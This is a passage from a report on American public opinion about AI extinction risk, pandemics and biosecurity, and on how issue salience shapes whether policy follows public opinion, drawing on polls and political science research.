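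In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two as about equal in impact, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some participants may have been unable to take the extinction scenario seriously enough to rate it at face value, or the ten-point scale may have been too narrow to capture the difference. These ratings are judgements about outcomes, so they don't establish that people *worry* more about immediate harms.

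Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Its effects on ratings of immediate harms were inconsistent. In the first experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so some results were likely to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051, against 0.05). The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

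So the experiments contain no reliable sign that warnings about extinction make people less worried about present harms. But they don't fully test the critics' concern, because participants could rate every risk highly, whereas newspapers, funders and regulators have to choose what to spend time and money on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, likewise says that the finding counts against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Participants also saw the headlines only once, in 2024, and months of heavy coverage might have a different effect.

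### Who thinks of AI without a prompt?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, has tried to measure how many Americans think of AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. It reports that the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

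Each figure in this series is rough because the surveys use only about 300 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. The sampling error on the 24% is about five points either way. If all the samples were that size, the rise from 15% to 24% is too large to plausibly be chance, but it could partly reflect who uses Prolific.

It is also debatable what the question measures. As in the British survey by Elsey and Moss, everyone has to give three answers, so some people's third choice may be a guess rather than a real fear. A commenter on the results objected that people can know the arguments about AI and simply consider other causes more likely, and that the survey would wrongly count them as unaware. The survey's author agreed but doubted that this made much difference. He also admitted that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and said he did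 not consider the 24% "a very meaningful number" by itself. The upward trend is more believable than any of the four figures, and even at the highest figure, three-quarters of the sample thought of other things first.

### How firm are these attitudes?

In two surveys, people who reported knowing more about AI or using it more were more likely to be concerned about it, which suggests that the concern doesn't come from ignorance. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* found that the share of people who call themselves knowledgeable rose from 64% to 70% in two years while opinion of AI got worse.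 All of these surveys rely on people's own estimates of their knowledge or use, and worried people may read more about AI because they are worried, but none of the results suggest that familiarity makes the concern go away.

But the concern doesn't seem to rest on a detailed picture of the future. In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans how AI compares with professionals at various tasks, and how it will compare in ten years. For creating software, 34% said AI was already better, and 37% said it would be better in a decade. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. Most warnings about extinction assume that AI will become much more capable, but these respondents, as a group, expected almost no improvement. Many people who tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity are probably expressing distrust or dread without a particular sequence of events in mind.

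That would help explain why the results vary so much with the wording. Three polls within about four months of 2026 measured how many Americans were worried about extinction. The Argument found 27% when it asked whether extinction was likely, Politico found 63% by counting anyone who saw at least a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac found 73% when it asked about concern that AI could "potentially" threaten survival. These results are compatible, because each question sets a lower bar than the one before, but any one of them reflects the pollster's wording as much as public opinion.

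Support for stopping AI development depends just as much on how the question is asked. Politico's poll offered two options, and 48% wanted a pause while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop while 47% preferred that they slow down. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause on some AI research when it told respondents that technology leaders disagreed about it, and YouGov found 58% to 61% with other wordings. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results don't suggest that support for a halt has grown the way concern has.

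The clearest change is that concern about AI now differs by party. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause, and Republicans were slightly more likely to pick AI as the top extinction threat (6% against 3%). A study of 16 concerns about AI by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning, also found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

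President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and promoted AI as an economic priority, so Republicans may be following his lead and Democrats reacting against it. If so, opinion could shift again when party leaders change their positions. The gap between the parties is narrower on extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity almost certain. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

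## Why does public concern about pandemics and bioweapons fade?

While concern about AI was growing, pandemics almost disappeared from the problems that Americans call serious. Gallup found that 13% of Americans named COVID-19 as the country's most important problem in March 2020, and 45% did in April. Over the previous two decades, only the economy had drawn a clearly larger share, at 58% in November 2008. The share naming COVID-19 in Gallup's polls fell to 25% by March 2021 and 20% by April. Gallup's *Sharply Fewer in U.S. Cite COVID-19 as Nation's Top Problem* (2021) reported 15% in May and 8% in June.

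Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has people choose the three most serious issues facing the country from a list. This method gives higher numbers than Gallup's open question, so the two series can't be combined.

| Share choosing the issue as one of their three | 2022 | 2023 | Early 2024 | Later in 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 52.1% | 20.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
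| Emerging pandemic threats other than COVID-19 | Apparently not on the list | 8.5% | 5.1% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Climate change | 26.5% | 28.1% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

The 2026 column appears to come from an online survey of 1,007 adults in early January, described in Albany CEO's *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science* (2026).

The fall in concern about COVID-19 doesn't prove that people stopped caring about pandemics, because the disease was killing far fewer people by 2026 and so, in Wlezien's terms, the problem had shrunk. The figures for other pandemic threats are better evidence. The share of people who chose a new pandemic fell by 70% between 2023 and 2026, and nothing suggests that the risk fell that much. Changes to the list of options explain little of this drop, because the share had already fallen to 4.5% in late 2024, when people saw the same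 options as in 2023.

A large outbreak in 2026 didn't reverse the trend. Ebola had killed 5,678 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November, according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and WHO still classed the outbreak as an international emergency. Yet the category for cancer, diseases and viruses in Gallup's monthly table stayed below 0.5% from May to September.

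By contrast, Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* (2014) reported that 5% of Americans named Ebola as the top problem in October 2014. One patient, Thomas Eric Duncan, had just died of it in the United States, and two of his nurses had caught it. The epidemic in West Africa had killed roughly 4,500 people by then, not far below the 5,000 or so that WHO's figures imply for late October 2026. Since the death tolls were similar, Americans probably reacted in 2014 and not in 2026 because of the cases in the United States, though Ebola was also less familiar in 2014.

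Americans' confidence in the country's pandemic preparedness appears to have fallen along with their attention to pandemics, so feeling safer doesn't explain why they worry less. PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network's *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) found that in January 2023, 49% of Americans thought the country was better prepared for the next pandemic than it had been before COVID-19. In June 2026, only about a third thought it was better prepared than in 2020, and 40% thought it was less prepared, according to KFF (2026), a health research organisation. Many people also had no view on the response to the Ebola outbreak then under way. In the same poll, SSRS's *KFF Health Tracking Poll* (2026), 39% weren't sure whether the government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the country, and 42% weren't sure about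 its help in Africa.

Some pollsters have stopped asking about pandemics, so a recovery in concern would be easy to miss. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) covers 13 problems, including climate change, but no disease other than drug addiction.

### What people know about laboratories and engineered pathogens

Most of these polls ask about "pandemics" or "disease" without saying whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker. The best survey that separates accidents from attacks was done in 2017, before COVID-19. *Public awareness, acceptability and risk perception about infectious diseases dual-use research* (MacIntyre, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports this survey, which asked 552 adults in the United States and Australia about research meant to help people that could also harm them, such as gain-of-function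 experiments on influenza. About 77% had not heard of such research. Participants then read background information and case studies and answered the same questions again.

| View | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a laboratory accident is high or very high | 29% | 42% |
| Risk of bioterrorism is high or very high | 34% | 44% |
| Not confident that laboratories store engineered viruses securely | 35% | 52% |
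| Engineering influenza viruses is unacceptable | 28% | 44% |

The rise in concern after people read about laboratory research suggests that low concern partly reflects how few people know what happens in laboratories. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the rise may come from being asked repeatedly about danger. About two-thirds of people didn't change their minds about whether the research was acceptable.

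The argument over such research has become more public and more bitter since the pandemic, as Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) recounts, partly because COVID-19 might have come from a Chinese laboratory. Knowledge is still thin. In May 2026, 38% of likely voters said they were very or somewhat familiar with gain-of-function research and 55% said they were not, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026). In the next question, 79% gave a view on whether Anthony Fauci, a former senior government scientist, had told the truth about federal funding for it. At least 41% of the sample must therefore have judged Fauci's honesty without claiming to know the research well. (The question did include a short definition.)

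Many Americans believe COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A Morning Consult poll in June 2021 found that 46% of American adults thought the pandemic began with a laboratory accident and 26% thought it began naturally. In a later YouGov poll, 66% believed the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, according to America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory*. The project, which is partisan, argues that this belief makes people more likely to support a ban on gain-of-function research. That is plausible, but people who blame a laboratory for the last pandemic may not expect one to cause the next, and neither poll asked about future accidents.

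Survey questions about AI-assisted bioweapons are a worse measure of public concern. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 63% of Americans thought people could soon use AI in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or to blackmail users. That figure would include people worried only about blackmail.

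In a survey of 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents expected AI to do more good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention than in any other area. They also rated biosecurity as a smaller problem today than everything else listed except AI. The forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI* reports these results and contrasts them with experts' warnings that AI could help people make dangerous viruses. But it adds that many respondents were probably thinking of help with another pandemic like COVID-19, so their optimism doesn't mean they had considered engineered pathogens and dismissed them.

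There seems to be no good recent survey in which the same people separately rated their concern about a natural pandemic, a laboratory accident, a deliberate attack and an AI-assisted attack. In Chapman University's survey, half of Americans say they fear biological warfare, but they might be thinking of a hostile state, a terrorist or a scenario from a film.

There is more evidence on safeguards, but most of it concerns spending. Before COVID-19, 89% of Americans wanted the federal government to fund programmes abroad that detect outbreaks, although only 34% expected an epidemic with American cases within ten years, according to Infection Control Today. In the January 2023 poll, 66% supported federal investment in preparedness. The sponsors, both of which advocate such investment, also asked how much people would personally pay each year, and calculated that taxpayers might contribute as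 much as $83.5 billion. That estimate uses the average answer of $580, which was raised by a few very large answers. Using the median answer of $25 gives $3.6 billion, and about 36% of the usable answers were zero.

Specialists also want companies that make custom DNA to check each order for dangerous sequences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* calls this one of the least disruptive measures available. No national poll appears to have asked the public about such screening.

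### Why attention moves on

The best-known account of fading attention is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs set out in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. At first, only experts know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe society can solve the problem quickly. Their interest weakens once they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged, others bored, and a newer issue takes over. Afterwards the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes created during the alarm often survive.

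Parts of Downs's account fit COVID-19. People learned how much they had to give up to control a pandemic, and most Americans still support pandemic policies but worry about how officials carry them out, according to Mammoth Times' *Most Americans Support Pandemic Policies but Have Concerns About Implementation* (2025). But Downs was describing problems that hurt a minority and fade from view unsolved. COVID-19 disrupted nearly everyone's life, and Gallup linked the June 2021 drop in concern to vaccination and the end of restrictions, which were real progress. Downs's account better fits the fall in concern about *future* pandemics, because that problem was still unsolved.

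The cycle is also hard to test, because almost any rise and fall in attention would fit it. Tsung-Jen Shih, Rosalyna Wijaya and Dominique Brossard tried to test it in *Media Coverage of Public Health Epidemics* (2008), which examined how the New York Times covered mad cow disease, West Nile virus and avian flu. Coverage of all three followed events, such as new cases and government actions. This suggests that attention to disease doesn't fade on a fixed schedule and that a new case can revive it. Gallup (2014) made a similar prediction about Ebola that November, saying concern would be temporary unless more Americans caught the virus in the United States.

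Public attention does not always fall back to its earlier level after a spike. Gallup noticed in 2020 that mentions of race relations, which also rise and fall with events, had edged up over five years in the periods between spikes. Gallup's 2026 figures show no similar rise for disease.

#### Recent examples

In their 1973 paper *Availability*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them, because it is easier to think of words by their first letter.

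The same shortcut would make people overrate a danger just after it strikes and underrate it later. Justin Gallagher tested a similar idea in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), which tracked flood insurance across the United States. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to their old level. One flood is little evidence of the long-run risk, so well-informed buyers should have reacted less and forgotten less. Flood insurance is only a stand-in for pandemic concern, but the study shows people acting on a fading memory, not just giving pollsters different answers.

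Availability explains the contrast between Ebola in 2014 and 2026 quite well. It explains the years after COVID-19 less well, because nearly every adult can still easily recall the pandemic. What people recall may matter as much as how easily they recall it, and many remember an illness they recovered from.

The January 2023 poll offers some support for this. Its sponsors concluded that painful experiences drove support for federal preparedness funding. People who knew someone who died had about 28% higher odds of supporting it, with other factors held constant. But the sponsors' statistical table shows that people who had been ill with COVID-19 themselves had roughly half the odds of supporting it. The survey can't establish cause, because people who opposed precautions may have been more likely to catch the virus and less likely to support the funding.

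#### A limited capacity for worry

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about one danger leaves less for others. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed in 1991 that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in a 2006 article, *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*.

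COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it became a huge new worry within weeks. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents about climate change in April 2019 and June 2020. Their article, *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, reports little sign that climate concern had declined. Respondents rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

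In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (2023), Matthew Sisco and colleagues studied worry and attention separately. Attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. This fits the distinction between concern and salience, since only salience is limited.

The Research!America polls allow a rough check on whether COVID-19 had been crowding out climate change in particular. From 2022 to 2024 the shares for all the issues add up to 300%, so everyone chose three, and any share that COVID-19 lost had to go to other issues. Between 2022 and 2023 it lost 31.7 points. Inflation gained 19.1, the economy 9.0 and crime 7.7, while climate change gained only 1.6. If COVID-19 had been crowding it out, climate change should have gained more. The issues clearly competed for attention, but the cost of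 living gained the most. By the same reasoning, persuading people to worry less about climate change would probably do little to draw their attention to pandemics.

#### Large numbers of deaths

Few people would feel a hundred times as concerned about a pandemic that killed 100 million people as about one that killed a million. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this "psychic numbing". David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues measured it in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) by asking people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people a year and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The grant was the same size in both cases, so people were treating each life as worth less when more lives were at risk.

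A simple formula shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the concern that people feel, *C*, grows with the number of deaths, *N*, according to

$$C = N^{0.5}$$

If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, going from one million deaths to 100 million would make people only ten times as concerned. That exponent of 0.5 is illustrative, and nobody has measured one for pandemics.

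Numbing can help explain why an engineered pandemic causes little more concern than an ordinary one. Similarly, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the impact of human extinction from AI about the same as that of present harms. Numbing can't explain a fall in concern over time, because the next pandemic could kill as many people in 2026 as it could have in 2022. The explanation also warrants caution because a well-known related finding, that people give more to one identified victim than to a statistical group, did not replicate when Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023.

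#### News coverage

Most people learn about a distant outbreak only if journalists report it. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared news coverage of the 1968 presidential campaign with the issues that 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought most important. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. But editors may have been following their readers' interests, so the match doesn't show that coverage shaped voters' priorities.

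Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White solved that problem with an experiment, published in 2017 as *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let them choose at random when to run stories on agreed policy topics. Over the following week, the stories produced extra social media posts on those topics equal to about 63% of a normal day's total. The experiment measured what people talked about, which is closer to salience than to worry.

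Gallagher's study of flood insurance also found an effect of news. In towns that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area, purchases rose by a third as much as in the flooded towns. News can evidently substitute in part for experience. If coverage of disease follows new cases, as Shih and colleagues found, there will be little of it in the long gaps between outbreaks, when governments have the most time to prepare.

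### What is particular to biology

When a laboratory fixes a faulty seal, or health workers stop an outbreak at ten cases, nobody can point to the pandemic they prevented. Voters seem to give little credit for this kind of work. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 study of American counties, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, although they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. The study covered mostly storms and floods, but pandemic preparedness is, if anything, less visible than flood defenses such as levees.

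Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about COVID-19. In November 2020, 78% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans named it the most urgent health problem, according to The Hill's *Record number of Americans name coronavirus as most urgent health problem* (2020). In June 2021, Gallup asked about the country's top problem of any kind, and 12% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans named COVID-19. In Morning Consult's poll, 70% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats believed the virus had leaked from a laboratory.

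So Democrats have tended to worry more about the disease, and Republicans have tended to be more suspicious of the laboratory. A broad biosecurity campaign might appeal to both groups, or each might object to the part it dislikes. In the poll by PAX sapiens and Pandemic Action Network, party mattered far more than experience to views on spending. The poll's statistical model implies that the odds of supporting federal preparedness funding were more than five times as high for a Democrat as for an otherwise similar Republican. Brownstein (2026) reports in *Poll* that trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which would normally warn Americans of a new outbreak, has since fallen sharply.

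Secrecy is another reason concern fades. Climate scientists can describe the worst case in full because nobody can use the description to warm the planet, but a virologist who explains exactly how to make a virus spread more easily may help an attacker. When two research groups planned to publish methods for making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals, a US advisory board first recommended that they leave out the molecular details, as MacIntyre and colleagues recount. The board allowed publication after an intense debate.

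Officials are sensibly cautious about recipes, but they also withhold much more than that. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the health department tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and what the risks are, but doesn't report this more widely. Some of the department's officials favoured sharing general information with the public. Journalists and campaigners therefore have little to work with between accidents. It is hard to say how much this lowers concern, though MacIntyre and colleagues found that people rated the risks higher after reading about them.

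People do express doubts about the country's preparedness for biological threats when attacks are in the news for other reasons. In April 2026, during the conflict with Iran, a poll by the group Defend Forgotten America found that 9% of Americans thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, 44% thought it was somewhat prepared, and about a third thought it was not prepared at all (Lucas, 2026, *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared*). Terrorism was the leading national security concern in the same poll, so respondents may have been answering about terrorism in general.

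### Why concern about climate change lasted longer

Climate change regularly returns to the news. Heatwaves, floods and fires happen every year, many of them in rich countries with large media industries. The United Nations holds a climate summit almost every year, and its scientific panel publishes major assessments every several years. Environmental groups with paid staff and millions of supporters can use each of these events to make their case. Pandemic preparedness also has advocates, including the network behind the 2023 poll, but they have no mass membership on that scale.

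In the same 1972 essay, Downs argued that interest in the environment would fade more slowly than interest in most problems, partly because pollution is visible, threatens almost everyone and can be blamed on a small group of polluters. A virus, by contrast, is invisible until it makes people ill, and after a natural outbreak there may be nobody obvious to blame.

Weather probably matters less to public concern about climate change than campaigners often assume. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, a 2019 review of 73 papers by Peter Howe and colleagues, found mixed evidence that people's experience of weather changes their views. Local temperatures and extreme events had at most a weak effect. Campaign groups and regularly scheduled reports may therefore do more than weather to sustain attention, although nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

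In the Research!America polls from 2022 to 2024, between 26% and 28% of Americans kept choosing climate change, while the share choosing COVID-19 dropped from 52.1% to 5.6%. Climate change then lost almost half of its share, falling from 27.4% in early 2024 to 14.5% in 2026, despite its summits, reports and campaign groups. The addition of immigration to the list of issues probably doesn't explain this drop, because immigration was already on the early 2024 list. People also chose about 7% fewer issues in total in 2026, but that accounts for only a small part of the drop.

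## Does public opinion change policy, and does salience matter?

Fading interest in pandemics would make little difference to preparedness if governments ignored public opinion. Political scientists have mostly used one of two measures to test whether governments follow public opinion. One is responsiveness, the degree to which policy moves in the direction the public wants, and the other is congruence, whether the policy in place matches what most people want. A government can achieve one without the other. If support for a carbon tax rises from 20% to 45% and the legislature then introduces a small one, policy has responded to opinion, but most people still don't support the tax.

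### How often policy matches opinion

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared American polls with American policy from 1935 to 1979. They found 357 cases in which public opinion on a policy changed significantly. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of these cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in 33%. When policy did change, it therefore moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with half if its direction had been random. The match was closest for large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues.

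Page and Shapiro seem to have judged an issue's salience by how few people answered "don't know" when asked about it, according to old student notes on Wikisum. This is a much lower standard than being named the country's top problem. Even so, AI and synthetic biology drew more "don't know" answers than climate change in GovAI's 2018 survey.

Twenty years later, the sociologist Paul Burstein pooled 30 studies in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the relationships the studies tested, and the effect was large enough to matter in practice in at least a third. Salience made the effect stronger. Burstein also warned that researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, so their results may not apply to less prominent ones.

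*Democracy's Denominator* suggests that he was right to worry. It starts with hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, whether or not pollsters had asked about them, and finds little or no relationship between opinion and policy across them. A study that began with polls would miss many biosecurity measures, such as the screening of DNA orders.

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, found that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time, across 39 policies in all 50 American states. National polls include too few people from small states to show what people there want, so Lax and Phillips modelled how support varied with age, education, race and other traits, then weighted the results by each state's demographic makeup.

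They also found that policy was highly responsive to opinion, but responsive policy can still differ from what the majority wants. Suppose that support for a measure ranges from 55% to 85% across the states, and that a state adopts it only when support passes 70%. Opinion then determines which states act, but every state between 55% and 70% goes without a measure that most of its people want. Salience was one of the largest influences on whether policy matched majority opinion, along with term limits and how professional the legislature was. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* later re-examined seven prominent health and immigration policies and found that the mismatch had shrunk somewhat. States were more likely to move toward the majority's position when the majority was large.

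Poll questions simplify the laws they describe, so an apparent mismatch between opinion and policy can come from the question. Matsusaka (2025) avoided this problem by studying laws that citizens had petitioned to put on the ballot. Voters decided whether to keep each law, which showed district opinion on the same text that legislators had voted on. The study covers 32 laws in nine states and 4,094 votes by legislators (Matsusaka 2024, draft). Legislators sided with the majority in their district 66% of the time. Opponents had to collect enough signatures to trigger each vote, so these laws were unusually contentious, and the figure may not hold for less contentious ones.

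An earlier version of the same study, covering 25 laws, found that legislators whose own preferences conflicted with their district's voted with the district only 29% of the time. It found no reliable link between media attention and voting with the district. Much of the 66% may therefore come from legislators who already share their voters' views. These results are some of the better evidence against the idea that publicity makes legislators follow their voters, although the sample consisted of contentious laws and so included few obscure ones for comparison.

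### Does the average voter have any influence?

The most famous challenge to these findings comes from Martin Gilens, who collected poll results on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and recorded whether each happened within four years. Using these data, Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence on policy, and that average citizens had little or none. If they are right, greater public concern about AI or pandemics would achieve little or nothing unless the affluent shared it.

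Gilens and Page defined "affluent" as the 90th income percentile, which makes the influence of the affluent hard to separate from that of the middle class, because the two groups mostly agree. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that they took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, about 90% (figures reported in Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich*, 2016). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the middle class's influence when the two groups' opinions are so similar.

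Gilens responds to the point about agreement in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*. He argues that if middle-class people get what they want only when richer people want it too, their success is a coincidence and they have no power of their own. He also reported that the affluent were twice as likely to get policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle class had done equally well on those proposals, about 20 policy outcomes would have been different over more than two decades.

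*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) reopened the dispute in May 2026 with a reanalysis. To separate rich from poor, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these, the policies that the rich liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass at any given level of support, and they tended to have low support among the poor. Greater support from poor people went with a better chance of passing both for these policies and for those that the poor liked more. Combining the two sets hides the influence of the poor, an example of Simpson's paradox, because it mixes policies that were unpopular with the poor but often passed with policies that were popular with them but often failed.

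Enns tested the explanation by simulating a country in which rich and poor had equal influence. In that simulation, Gilens's method estimated the influence of the poor at −0.01 and of the rich at 0.49, almost the same as its estimates of 0.02 and 0.46 for the real United States. When Enns allowed for the different passage rates of the two sets of policies, the estimates for the United States became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

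However, this doesn't prove that the poor have influence. In further simulations, Enns made policy follow only one income group, and the corrected method still showed influence for both because their opinions were so similar. The data therefore aren't enough to tell which income group politicians listen to. But policy does track the public as a whole, even after allowing for what interest groups wanted. The estimated link was 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, and the difference between the public and business could be due to chance. The claim that ordinary voters have no influence has therefore lost its main support, though business influence still looks large.

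### The public as a thermostat

A poll that asks whether the government should do more about a threat measures two things at once, namely how much action people want and how much they think they already have. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, separated them. Let *P*\* be the amount of policy the public wants and *P* the amount in place. The public's relative preference, *R*, is the difference:

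$$R = P^* - P$$

When policy catches up with what people want, *R* falls, just as a thermostat stops calling for heat once the room is warm. Demand for more action can therefore drop although people value the goal as much as ever. The other half of the model describes how governments react. In a simple version, policy changes each year in proportion to the previous year's unmet demand:

$$P_t - P_{t-1} = b \times R_{t-1}$$

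Here *b* is responsiveness. It would be zero if politicians ignored the public, and it should be higher on issues that voters watch. (A realistic version would add other influences, such as the economy and the party in power.)

Suppose the strictness of safety rules runs from 0 to 100, the public wants 60, and the rules now stand at 20. The table tracks two such issues, a salient one with *b* at 0.5 and an obscure one with *b* at 0.05.

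| Year | Salient issue: rules in place | Salient issue: unmet demand | Obscure issue: rules in place | Obscure issue: unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 22 | 38 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 2.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |

After four years, the rules on the salient issue nearly match what people want, while the rules on the obscure issue have hardly changed. A poll that asked about "more action" in year 4 would find much stronger demand on the obscure issue, so strong demand can be a sign that a government has not responded to public opinion.

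Suppose that frightening news raises the amount people want from 60 to 80 on both issues. The following year, rules on the salient issue rise by about 11 points and those on the obscure issue by fewer than 3. If the news also makes the obscure issue salient, raising its *b* to 0.5, its rules rise by 26 points that year, because so much demand had gone unmet. In this model, a rise in concern has a small effect by itself and a large one if salience also rises.

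Wlezien's own evidence is about how the public reacts to policy. He compared American spending decisions from 1977 to 1991 with net demand for more spending, which is the share of people who said the government was spending too little minus the share who said it was spending too much. When Congress raised defence funding by 1% after inflation, net demand for defence spending fell by 2.7 points. The same increase in overall social spending lowered net demand for social programmes by only 0.18 points. When he looked at environmental funding separately, he detected no reaction.

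Wlezien suggests that people heard much less about the budgets of particular social programmes. The public would presumably hear even less about money for disease surveillance, and so would neither reward an increase nor notice a cut. In that case, the thermostatic model can't explain why worry about pandemics fell after 2022. Fifteen years of spending data also provide little basis for conclusions about AI rules or laboratory safety, which have no budget line that people could want raised or lowered. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien's *Degrees of Democracy* (2010) added Britain and Canada and found that both halves of the model generally worked better for more salient kinds of spending.

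### Who makes policy when few voters are watching

Governments make most of their rules on subjects that hardly any voter follows. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls this quiet politics. He studied it by comparing the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. In a hostile takeover, someone buys a company against its managers' wishes. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of his book, the rules differed greatly between the countries, but in all four they matched what the managers of large firms wanted, often despite strong political opposition.

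The managers won partly because they knew more about the subject than anyone else involved. Legislators and journalists deferred to them, and governments let them sit on the committees that wrote the rules. In 1997, for example, the Dutch set up the Peters Committee to write a voluntary code of good corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. Dutch companies then largely ignored its forty recommendations. The managers had kept their defences against takeovers, which they cared about most, even though the code looked like a failure of self-regulation.

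These advantages shrink when voters start to pay attention. As Culpepper (2010) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Accounting firms lost much of their quiet influence after the American energy company Enron collapsed, because their conflicts of interest had become a public scandal. The scandal gave politicians a reason to take the firms on and business reporters a reason to learn the technical details.

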